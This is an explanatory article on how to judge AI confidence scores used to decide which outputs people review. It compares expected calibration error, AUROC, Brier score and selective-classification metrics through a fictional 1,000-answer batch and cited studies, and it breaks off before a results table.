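# Metrics for uncertainty when confidence decides which AI outputs people review

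## What must a metric tell someone who decides which AI outputs to review?

A confidence score is a number attached to one output of an AI system, such as an answer or a label, and a higher number marks the output as more likely to be correct. Organisations use these scores to decide which outputs people review. A system may produce thousands of outputs a day when reviewers can check only a few hundred, so reviewers get the low-confidence outputs and the rest go out unchecked. If wrong outputs often have high confidence, they go out unchecked while reviewers spend their time on correct ones. Researchers judge confidence scores with several metrics, including expected calibration error, the area under the ROC curve, risk-coverage curves and the share of errors that reviewers catch within a set budget. These metrics can rank the same two scores differently.

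A classifier produces a probability for each possible label, and its confidence score is usually the largest of them. Text from a language model doesn't come with a single score like this, so developers build one from the probabilities of the individual words, from the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, or from a second pass in which the model judges its own answer. In every case the score has to concern whether the output is correct, which is easy to confuse with the probability of one particular label. A toxicity filter that gives a comment a 2% chance of being toxic is very confident that the comment is harmless. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates review by toxicity from review by uncertainty, which is highest at a predicted probability of one half. Review by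 uncertainty did better in the paper's tests.

Content moderation is the best-known setting with too few reviewers. In an account of its process updated in November 2024, Meta says that software settles the clear cases and people judge the difficult ones. The order of review depends on severity and speed of spread as well as the likelihood of a violation, so confidence is only one factor. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over more enforcement work, while people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian report in which employees describe "skeleton teams", some at half or two-thirds of their former size. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional and says the new systems make fewer mistakes than people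 do.

Language-model assistants create the same shortage. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, consider assistants that write more answers than people can check before users see them, so every wrong answer below the review cutoff reaches users uncorrected. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports the share of errors caught in financial question answering when reviewers see between 10% and 30% of the answers. When reviewers saw 20%, policies that ranked answers by signals in the model's output caught only 7–25% of the wrong answers that the models had given confidently, while random selection would catch 20%.

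### A batch of 1,000 answers

In a fictional example, an assistant has written 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 50. They can use either of two confidence scores, A or B, to choose which 50. Each score divides the answers into four bands, and all the answers in a band have the same confidence value. The bands are the same sizes under both scores, but an answer may be in a different band under A than under B.

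| Band | Answers | Confidence, score A | Wrong answers, score A | Confidence, score B | Wrong answers, score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 50 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.667 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.933 | 20 |
| 4 (highest) | 500 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100 | | 100 |

In daily use nobody sees the columns of wrong answers. Filling them in takes a test set in which someone has checked everything.

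Suppose for now that reviewers recognise and correct every wrong answer they see. Kivlichan and colleagues make the same simplification and call their simulated moderator an oracle. Fifty reviews cover exactly band 1, where reviewers catch 40 errors with score A and 25 with score B. Fifty answers drawn at random would contain 5 errors on average, since one answer in ten is wrong. A perfect ordering would put all the wrong answers first, so all 50 reviewed answers would be wrong.

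The error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong before any review, here 10%. The review budget is the number or share of outputs that people can check, here 50, or 5%. Coverage is the share released without review, which is one minus the budget share, or 95%. Error capture is the share of all wrong outputs that fall inside the reviewed set, and unlike the first three metrics, it depends on the choice of score. Review precision is the share of reviewed outputs that were wrong.

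| Order of review | Errors caught in 50 reviews | Error capture | Review precision | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 40 | 40% | 80% | 60 |
| Score B | 25 | 25% | 50% | 75 |
| Random (average) | 5 | 5% | 10% | 95 |
| Perfect | 50 | 50% | 100% | 50 |

Error capture and review precision are both calculated from the number of errors caught, and people mix them up. A reviewer using score A finds errors in four out of five answers they check, which makes the system seem excellent, but 60 of the 100 wrong answers have gone out. Different names in almost every paper add to the confusion. Kivlichan and colleagues call review precision "review efficiency", while Park and colleagues report a "wrong-answer exposure ratio", which is one minus error capture.

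Even the perfect ordering captures only half of the 100 errors, because people can review only 50 outputs. Such ceilings also occur in real evaluations and can make a good result look poor. Park and colleagues' test set has 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, and their main comparison allows 144 reviews, so no method could capture more than 40% of the errors. A ranking by estimated risk captured 39.5%, half a percentage point below the maximum. A capture figure is hard to interpret without the review budget and the error rate.

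### Fixed budgets and fixed thresholds

Reviewing the 50 least confident answers is a fixed-budget policy. *PairAudit* (2026) describes the standard form, in which reviewers start with the least confident item and work upward until they have used their allotted reviews. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add a rule for ties: choose at random among the items that share the cutoff score, and average the results over the possible selections. In the fictional batch, the tie rule matters when the budget ends inside a band. With 80 reviews, reviewers would draw 30 items at random from band 2 and could expect to find another 2 errors using score A, or another 10 using score B.

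The alternative is a threshold policy, under which people review every output below a set confidence, however many there are. Slides by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describe such a policy for coding workplace injury reports. Software assigns a code when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise the agency uses the code a person chose. To find the threshold, staff try different settings and compare the resulting codes with a gold standard. For 2018, the agency estimated that software would assign 60% to 98% of the codes, depending on what the code described.

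If a harder batch arrives and confidence drops across the board, a team with a fixed budget still reviews 50 answers, and its cutoff falls to a lower confidence value. A team with a fixed threshold has more answers to review and needs more hours to do it. Some organisations combine the two policies. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems could remove a post automatically when they rated a violation as nearly certain, and ranked less certain cases for its review teams.

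They also place different demands on the score. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) works this out for classifiers that may decline to predict, which amounts to passing the case to a person. In the oldest version of the problem, which Chow posed in 1970, wrong predictions and rejections each carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimize the expected total. The best rule is to reject a case whenever the expected loss from predicting exceeds the penalty for rejecting. In the paper's bounded-coverage model, rejection carries no penalty. The operator fixes the share of cases that the system must handle alone and looks for the lowest error rate among them.

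Franc and colleagues prove that the solutions have the same form. Each releases the cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and chooses at random for cases exactly at it. They differ in how the threshold is set. With explicit costs, the threshold is the cost of rejection, so anyone who applies it directly needs a score that equals the true expected loss. With a fixed share, the threshold is the point in the ranking where that share is reached, so any score that ranks the cases correctly will select the same ones, even if its values are not expected losses.

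The fictional batch shows how much this can matter. Suppose a released error costs eight times as much as a review. Reviewing an answer is then worthwhile if its chance of being wrong exceeds one in eight, which means its confidence is below 0.875. With score B, this rule sends bands 1 and 2 to reviewers, a total of 200 answers with 75 errors. With score A, it sends bands 1, 2 and 3, a total of 500 answers with only 70 errors. Counting each review as 1 and each released error as 8, the total cost is 400 with score B and 740 with score A, even though score A was clearly better for 50 reviews.

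Most of that gap comes from score A's inaccurate confidence values. The 450 answers in its bands 2 and 3 have confidence of 0.70 and 0.80, but only one in fifteen is wrong, well below the one in eight that would justify a review. With accurate values, the same rule would have stopped reviewing after band 1, for a total of 530. The remaining difference of 130 comes from how score A orders the answers. It spreads 60 errors thinly over its upper three bands, where no threshold can catch them without also sending many correct answers to review.

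Confidence values need to be accurate probabilities only when someone sets the threshold as a probability, such as "review anything with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong". The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead chose its threshold by testing settings against known answers. A threshold chosen that way works on any scale, as long as a given confidence value means the same thing from one batch to the next.

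### Right numbers and right order

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a score gives 200 answers a confidence of 0.70, about 140 of them should be right. Score B is perfectly calibrated because each of its values equals the accuracy of its band. Score A is miscalibrated. It assigns 0.60 to 50 answers, of which only 10 are correct, and 0.70 to the 150 answers in band 2, of which 140 are correct.

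Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, is the tendency of correct outputs to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every value of score A would turn 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.36, 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81. This would change its calibration, but the reviewers would still get the same 50 answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change selective accuracy, which is the accuracy of the outputs that remain after the least confident are set aside. Gulati and Wunder conclude that only the order matters when review capacity is fixed, though calibration may matter under other policies.

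Neither calibration nor correct ranking guarantees the other. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, consider one wrong answer and one correct answer. If both have a confidence of 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of the answers with that confidence are right, but a reviewer with time for only one answer can do no better than choose at random. If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the correct one 0.99, the scores are wildly overconfident, but they rank the answers perfectly, and a reviewer who checks the less confident answer finds the error. The first problem can occur in a batch of any size. A score that gave all 1,000 answers in the batch a confidence of 0.90 would match the overall accuracy exactly but would be useless for choosing which 50 to review.

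Some metrics mix the two properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Lamb and colleagues give its standard decomposition:

Brier score = calibration error + outcome variance − resolution

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the confidence and the true chance of being correct. The outcome variance depends only on the overall error rate. Resolution measures how much the true chance of being correct varies from one input to another, and is closely related to ranking. The Brier score can therefore improve because the confidence values are better calibrated, even if the order of the outputs stays the same. Kivlichan and colleagues object to the Brier score for content moderation on similar grounds, because the system uses uncertainty to rank comments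 and the Brier score measures that ranking only indirectly.

The most common metric for ranking alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct outputs above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. A value of 1 means that every correct output has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong outputs tend to have the higher confidence.

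The fictional batch contains 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, so AUROC summarises 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and each pair counts the same. That weighting is odd for a team with 50 reviews, because in a large share of those pairs both answers are far above the cutoff and go out unreviewed whichever ranks higher.

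## What does expected calibration error measure, and how reliable is the number?

AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs. Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the confidence values themselves, and measures how far they lie, on average, from the real chance of being correct. Suppose a system gives an output the confidence c. Of all the outputs it would ever produce with that confidence, some share is correct, and the true calibration error averages the distance between this share and c:

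true calibration error = average of |P(correct | c) − c|

P(correct | c) is the awkward part. A single output is either right or wrong, and many scores hardly ever give two outputs the same value, so a test set may contain just one output with a confidence of 0.8137. The usual way round this is to sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare accuracy with mean confidence in each bin:

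ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

In the fictional batch, the four bands can serve as bins. For score A the sum is:

| Band | Share of outputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.933 | 0.233 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.933 | 0.133 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
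| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.115 |

Score A's confidence is off by 11.5 percentage points on average. Score B, which is perfectly calibrated, has an ECE of 0.

Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it doesn't show whether a score is too confident or not confident enough. Score A is too confident in band 1 and not confident enough in every other band. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, therefore reports a signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) alongside the ECE. For score A this is 0.825 − 0.900, or −0.075. Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) also lists the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which for score A is the 0.40 in band 1.

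Naeini and colleagues introduced ECE under this name in 2015, and Guo and colleagues used it in 2017 to show that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues report in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022) that the most popular version uses 15 equal-width bins. They prefer to read the first E as "estimated" rather than "expected", because the binned figure only estimates the true calibration error.

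Work on language models still routinely reports expected calibration error, but the best-known public figure is a variant, the root-mean-square calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions, and each model states a confidence along with its answer. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) page lists the error beside the accuracy. This variant squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Score A would get 0.149 instead of 0.115. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, in a version from March 2026, lists errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracies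 range from 32% to 46%.

On a test this hard, much of the calibration error is the gap between high stated confidence and low overall accuracy. A model can reduce it by stating lower confidence on every answer, even if it is no better at judging which answers are right. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors on the benchmark than their predecessors. That drop alone doesn't show that the newer models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

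### What bins do to the result

The same confidence values can give quite different ECEs under different binning rules, as the table below shows for three models. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examines the published confidence values of the first, a decision model called Laya. The other two are from *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which asked language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

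| Binning rule | Laya | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bins, equal width | 0.133 | | |
| 10 bins, equal width | 0.143 | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 15 bins, equal width | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20 bins, equal width | 0.156 | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| 10 bins, equal number of outputs | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0.078 |

GPT-5.2's ECE is twice as high in the fourth row as in the fifth, although the answers and stated confidence are the same. ECE is especially sensitive to bin boundaries for language models because they tend to state confidence in round numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, the three most common confidence values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses. A single bin can therefore hold most of the test set, and moving its boundary can shift hundreds of answers into another bin.

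The ECE rises from 10 to 20 equal-width bins because the 20 bins split each of the original ten in half, and splitting a bin can raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If both halves are overconfident, their contributions add up to that of the whole bin, so the ECE stays the same. If one half is overconfident and the other underconfident, their errors offset each other in the whole bin but are counted separately after the split, so the ECE rises.

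With only two equal-width bins, score A's ECE is 0.075 instead of 0.115. All its values lie between 0.60 and 0.90, so the whole batch falls in the upper bin, and the ECE is the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. The ECE is lower because the overconfidence in band 1, where 40 of the 50 answers are wrong, offsets some of the underconfidence elsewhere.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a harsher case, in which a model's true accuracy alternates between 20 points above and below the stated probability, over 25 full cycles across the range. The true squared calibration error is 0.04, but ten bins can recover at most 0.016 of it, even with unlimited data. Real accuracy curves are probably smoother. Roelofs and colleagues argue that for models trained in the standard way, true accuracy should rise steadily with confidence, which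 would rule out alternation like this. A rising curve can still cross from overconfident to underconfident inside a bin, however.

In two of these studies, the choice of bins didn't change which method looked best. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* compares Laya's published values with two sets of recalibrated ones (recalibration passes the values through a function that brings them closer to observed accuracy), and the ranking is the same under all five binning rules. Dai and Wang's ranking of confidence scales also held at 10, 15 and 20 bins. But when Roelofs and colleagues used ECE with 15 equal-width bins to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, the pick agreed with a more careful estimate of the true error in only three cases. Good recalibration methods often differ only slightly, so the binning rule is more likely to affect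 which one looks best.

### Noise, labels and subgroups

More bins reduce cancellation, but each bin then holds fewer outputs, so its accuracy is a noisier estimate. If 100 outputs each have a confidence of 0.90 and a 90% chance of being correct, the number of correct ones will rarely be exactly 90. The share of correct outputs has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and its average absolute distance from 0.90 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.024. Every bin has such a gap, and because ECE adds up absolute values, a positive gap in one bin can't offset a negative one in another. A perfectly calibrated score therefore has a positive ECE on almost any real test set. Score B's ECE is exactly 0 only because the numbers are fictional. If its values were the true probabilities, a fresh batch of 1,000 answers would give an ECE of about 0.013 on average.

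Roelofs and colleagues used simulation to measure the bias in ECE. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error exactly, and then drew artificial test sets from the curves. ECE overestimated the error most for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 outputs, and with fewer than 500 outputs, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Few organisations have 10,000 hand-checked outputs, so a drop in ECE from 0.03 to 0.02 after a system change may well be noise.

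Binning pushes the measured ECE down and sampling noise pushes it up, so in general a binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024, *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*). Assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, Futami and Fujisawa find that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size. With eight times as many outputs, the best number of bins only doubles, and their bound on the estimate's total error halves.

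All of this assumes that the labels are correct. If a label is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident mistake and makes the model seem more overconfident than it is. A FutureHouse investigation suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be incorrect. Label errors don't always change ECE much. When *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* dropped the items on which a second model disagreed with the stored label, Laya's ECE only fell from 0.143 to 0.138.

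An average over the whole test set can also hide a badly calibrated group. GPT-5.2's most common stated confidence was 95, and Dai and Wang found that its accuracy on those answers fell short by 6, 10 and 14 points on their three datasets. The average of 10 understates the problem on the worst dataset. The hidden gap can be much larger when confidence is too high for one group and too low for another. Suppose that 20 of the 500 answers in score B's top band concern medication doses, and that these include all 5 of the band's wrong answers. The dose answers have a confidence of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 75%. Because the other 480 answers are all correct, the band as a whole is still 99% correct, and score B still has an ECE of 0. Computing the ECE separately for each topic would expose the problem, but an estimate from only 20 answers would be very noisy.

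The last flaw is that a score can have a low ECE without separating correct answers from incorrect ones, even when ECE is estimated perfectly. The constant score, which gives every answer in the batch a confidence of 0.90, has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a similar problem in practice, where a uniformly confident model gets a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

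### Better estimators

Researchers have proposed many repairs, and most of them deal with one or two of these flaws.

The simplest alternative, usually called equal-mass binning, gives each bin the same number of outputs. Confidence values tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so equal-width bins put most outputs in one bin and leave others nearly empty. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, equal-mass bins consistently had less bias. But they can still combine groups with different calibration errors in the confidence range that matters most for review. With ten equal-mass bins of 100 answers, score A's lowest bin would contain all of band 1 and 50 answers from band 2. One group is overconfident and the other underconfident, so their errors partly cancel. If the 50 answers are typical of their band, the ECE drops from 0.115 to 0.092.

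Roelofs and colleagues' estimator, ECE-sweep, chooses the number of equal-mass bins automatically. It keeps adding bins and stops just before accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. In the test with ten image classifiers, it picked the right recalibration method seven times, compared with three for the standard ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its language-model results. ECE-sweep assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, which is risky for a score that ranks outputs badly. If the more confident half of the outputs is less accurate than the other half, the procedure stops at a single bin and measures only the overall difference between confidence and accuracy.

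Debiased estimators estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce in each bin and subtract it. This helps most when the model is close to perfectly calibrated, where Roelofs and colleagues found that a debiased estimator performed better than ECE-sweep. It doesn't correct for overconfident and underconfident predictions that cancel out within a bin.

Smoothed estimators replace bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values, so an output's contribution doesn't jump when its confidence crosses a bin boundary. *ConfidenceBench* and *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) both report a smooth ECE alongside the ordinary one. Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out if they occur at confidence values close enough to be averaged together.

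*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach that uses neither bins nor smoothing. It builds on the observation that calibration error equals the improvement in a suitable loss that the best possible recalibration would bring. The procedure splits the test set into five parts and uses four of them to fit a function that predicts accuracy from confidence. For each output in the fifth part, it uses only whether the predicted accuracy is above or below the stated confidence c. If y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the output contributes y − c when the prediction is above c and c − y when it is below. Each part takes a turn as the fifth, and the estimate is the average contribution across all outputs.

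For score A, the estimate averages 0.115 if the function gets every band's direction right. If it gets a band wrong, that band's contribution is negative and lowers the estimate. The expected value therefore never exceeds the true error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overestimate it. The procedure can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. For score A these are 0.020 and 0.095, and this breakdown is far more useful to a developer than the total.

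Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial labels so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same outputs overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13–34%. But the default V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins when measuring the ordinary absolute gap, and the estimators that fit and measure on the same outputs were better at ranking eight models by this error. The strongest results for V-ECE concern full probability vectors over many classes, which aren't needed when reviewers use a single confidence score. All the classifiers used tabular data, so it is unclear how much the results apply to language models that repeatedly state the same few numbers.

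Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE is even simpler to compute. It sorts the outputs by confidence, takes each output's residual y − c, and averages the products of neighbouring residuals:

rankECE = [(y₁ − c₁)(y₂ − c₂) + (y₂ − c₂)(y₃ − c₃) + …] / n

Two neighbouring outputs have nearly the same confidence, so their true gaps are usually nearly the same too. Because their random errors are independent, the noise averages out to zero when their residuals are multiplied, and the product is on average close to the square of the gap. This method requires no choice of bins. On product reviews, with four pretrained sentiment classifiers and samples of 100 to 10,000, rankECE came much closer than binned estimates did to a reference value from 50,000 reviews. It estimates the squared error, so score A's figure would be about 0.022, which is not comparable with an ECE of 0.115. The basic version assumes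 that no two outputs share a confidence value, but an extension handles ties.

No estimator of expected calibration error can be accurate for every possible confidence score, because the model's accuracy could jump up and down between the values that happen to occur in the test set. Chatterjee and Barber state a version of this result that rules out any guarantee without assumptions, however large the sample. In practice, some scores avoid this difficulty because they take few distinct values. The models in Dai and Wang's study used only 15 to 28, so each value can have its own bin. Overconfidence at one value then can't cancel underconfidence at another, but the estimates for rare values are still noisy. This noise matters a great deal to a review team because low confidence values are usually rare.

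### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins at all. It also can't reach its best value through calibration alone, since a constant confidence of 0.90 leaves a squared difference of 0.81 on every wrong answer. The decomposition given earlier, which Murphy published in 1973, shows why. Take a group of outputs with the same confidence c, of which a share a is correct. The average squared difference in the group is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which remains even when c equals a. Averaging over all groups, with m for the overall accuracy, gives:

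Brier score = average of (c − a)² + m(1 − m) − average of (a − m)²

The three terms are the calibration error (squared, so not the same as ECE), the outcome variance and the resolution. For the fictional batch they come to:

| Score | Calibration error | Outcome variance | Resolution | Brier score | Errors caught in 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0223 | 0.0900 | 0.0258 | 0.0865 | 40 |
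| A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0258 | 0.0642 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0206 | 0.0694 | 25 |
| Constant 0.90 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 5 (average) |

Recalibrated A is score A with each band's confidence set to that band's accuracy. Its Brier score is better by a quarter, but reviewers get the same 50 answers. Judged by the Brier score alone, score A looks worse than score B, even though score A has higher resolution and reviewers using it catch 15 more errors. The Brier score also wouldn't change if calibration error and resolution each fell by 0.01, even though the confidence values would then separate right from wrong answers less well.

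*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports this kind of conflict in real data. It compares three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models: the model's stated confidence, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE with ten bins (0.033) and agreement the highest (0.068). But agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and the best Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Overall accuracy was 28%, and recalibrated stated confidence mostly stayed close to that figure whatever the question, which made it a milder form of the constant score. The number of bins also mattered, since the internal classifier almost matched stated confidence with ten bins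 (0.034) but was clearly worse with fifteen (0.050 against 0.037).

Resolution is the more useful part for a review team, but it doesn't measure ranking either, because it ignores which group has the higher confidence. If score A were reversed, so that the worst band had the highest confidence, its resolution would still be 0.0258, but reviewers would start with the answers most likely to be correct. Only the calibration term would reflect the reversal.

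### What a perfect estimate would leave out

Calibration error doesn't measure how many wrong answers are at the bottom of the ranking, even when it is estimated perfectly. An estimator with no noise and no dependence on bins would give recalibrated A, score B and the constant score exactly 0, but 50 reviews would still catch 40 errors with recalibrated A, 25 with score B and about 5 with the constant score.

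When ECE is above 0, it gives little weight to the part of the batch that reviewers see. Every output counts equally, so band 1 has a weight of 5% and band 4 has a weight of 50%. If score A's confidence in band 1 were off by a further 10 points, its ECE would rise by 0.005. The same change in band 4 would add 0.05, although none of those answers is near the cutoff. ECE also doesn't account for the consequences of releasing an error, so a wrong medication dose and a misspelt street name count the same if their confidence is the same.

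## Does better calibration lead to more errors being caught?

Better calibration usually doesn't lead to more errors being caught when reviewers can check only a fixed number of outputs. If recalibration applies the same strictly increasing function to every confidence value, the outputs stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change. Reviewers who check the k outputs with the lowest confidence therefore catch the same errors as before.

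ECE, meanwhile, can fall to almost nothing, as with the recalibrated version of score A, provided that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises.

The argument holds only if recalibration applies a single, strictly increasing function to the confidence score itself. Many recalibration methods don't do this, so they can change which outputs people review, for better or worse.

### When recalibration changes the order

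Histogram binning sorts outputs into bins and replaces each output's confidence with its bin's observed accuracy, so all outputs in a bin are tied. Suppose a developer recalibrates score A with two bins, one for confidence below 0.80 and one for the rest. The lower bin contains bands 1 and 2, with 200 answers and 50 errors, so all 200 get a confidence of 0.75. The other 800 get 0.9375. The new score has an ECE of 0, but reviewers must now pick their 50 answers at random from the 200, and they catch 12.5 errors on average instead of 40. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025).

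Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function to the observed outcomes, also creates ties, but only where accuracy doesn't rise with confidence. Applied to score A, it would tie bands 2 and 3 at 0.933. A team with 200 reviews would check band 1 and then draw 150 of the 450 tied answers at random. They could expect to find 10 errors among these, as many as in band 2, so the tie wouldn't lower the expected number of errors caught. With little calibration data, however, isotonic regression can also tie groups whose accuracy really differs. A simple precaution with either method is to break ties by the original confidence.

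Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method for neural networks, works differently. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T before the conversion. A value of T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and so lowers the confidence. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and the order can't change. With three or more labels it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows:

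| Output | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, output 2 has the lower confidence because its top two labels are almost equally likely. A higher temperature shifts probability toward less likely labels. Output 1 has two labels that are moderately less likely than its top one, so its confidence falls below output 2's, and a reviewer with time for one output would now check output 1.

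Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because the confidence curves of two outputs cross only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't quite establish that swaps are rare, since a pair changes places whenever the crossing lies anywhere between the old temperature and the new one, so their frequency has to be measured. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier studies in which temperature scaling improved AUROC slightly, and their own results show almost no effect. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling can reorder outputs more because they transform the logits differently for each class, but in a 2024 study they cite by Le-Coz and colleagues, these methods consistently made AUROC worse.

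Recalibrating groups separately can also change the review order, often for the better. Score B gives the 20 answers about medication doses a confidence of 0.99, although 5 of them are wrong. If a developer recalibrates these answers separately, their confidence drops to 0.75, which puts them directly after bands 1 and 2 in the review order. A team with 220 reviews would then catch 80 errors instead of about 76, a gain that could not be predicted from Score B's ECE of 0. A team with 50 reviews would catch the same number of errors as before.

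### How far a ranking is from perfect

Rabanser and Papernot use the *selective classification gap* to measure how much a better order could improve accuracy among released outputs. If the overall accuracy is *a* and outputs are released in a perfect order, every released output is correct until coverage reaches *a*. Beyond that point, the best possible accuracy is *a* divided by the coverage. The gap is the difference between the best possible accuracy and the accuracy achieved with the real score at the same coverage.

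In the fictional batch, a is 0.90 and reviewing 50 answers leaves a coverage of 0.95, so the ceiling is 94.7%. With score A, 60 of the 950 released answers are wrong, so accuracy is 93.7% and the gap to the ceiling is 1.1 percentage points. With score B, 75 are wrong and the gap is 2.6 points.

The paper derives an upper bound on the gap:

gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + residual slack

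Bayes noise comes from inputs whose correct label nobody could predict with certainty. Approximation error arises when the model is too simple for the task. Statistical noise comes from measuring the gap on a limited number of outputs, and it shrinks with the square root of that number. The residual slack includes imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data the model meets in use. Ranking error is the term that matters most for choosing what to review. At coverage c it equals

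ranking error = average chance of being correct in the best share c − average chance of being correct in the released share c

"Best" here means the outputs with the highest true chance of being correct, not the ones that turn out to be correct. Suppose that the error rates in the fictional batch reflect true chances. Score A finds 15 more errors than score B in 50 reviews, so the best possible order must find at least 15 more than B's. Score B's ranking error at 95% coverage is therefore at least 15/950, or 1.6 percentage points, which is more than half of its gap. Strictly increasing recalibration can't reduce the ranking error because it doesn't change which outputs skip review.

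The bound does not break the gap down exactly, and its terms are not independent. For example, a larger model may have less approximation error and also rank its outputs better.

To see which methods reduce the gap in practice, Rabanser and Papernot trained three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared four sources of confidence:

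- Plain softmax uses the largest label probability.
- Temperature scaling adjusts that probability after training.
- Self-adaptive training revises uncertain labels while the network is learning.
- A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

The results below come from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment. Excess-AURC is the selective classification gap averaged over all coverage levels. Lower is better for both metrics.

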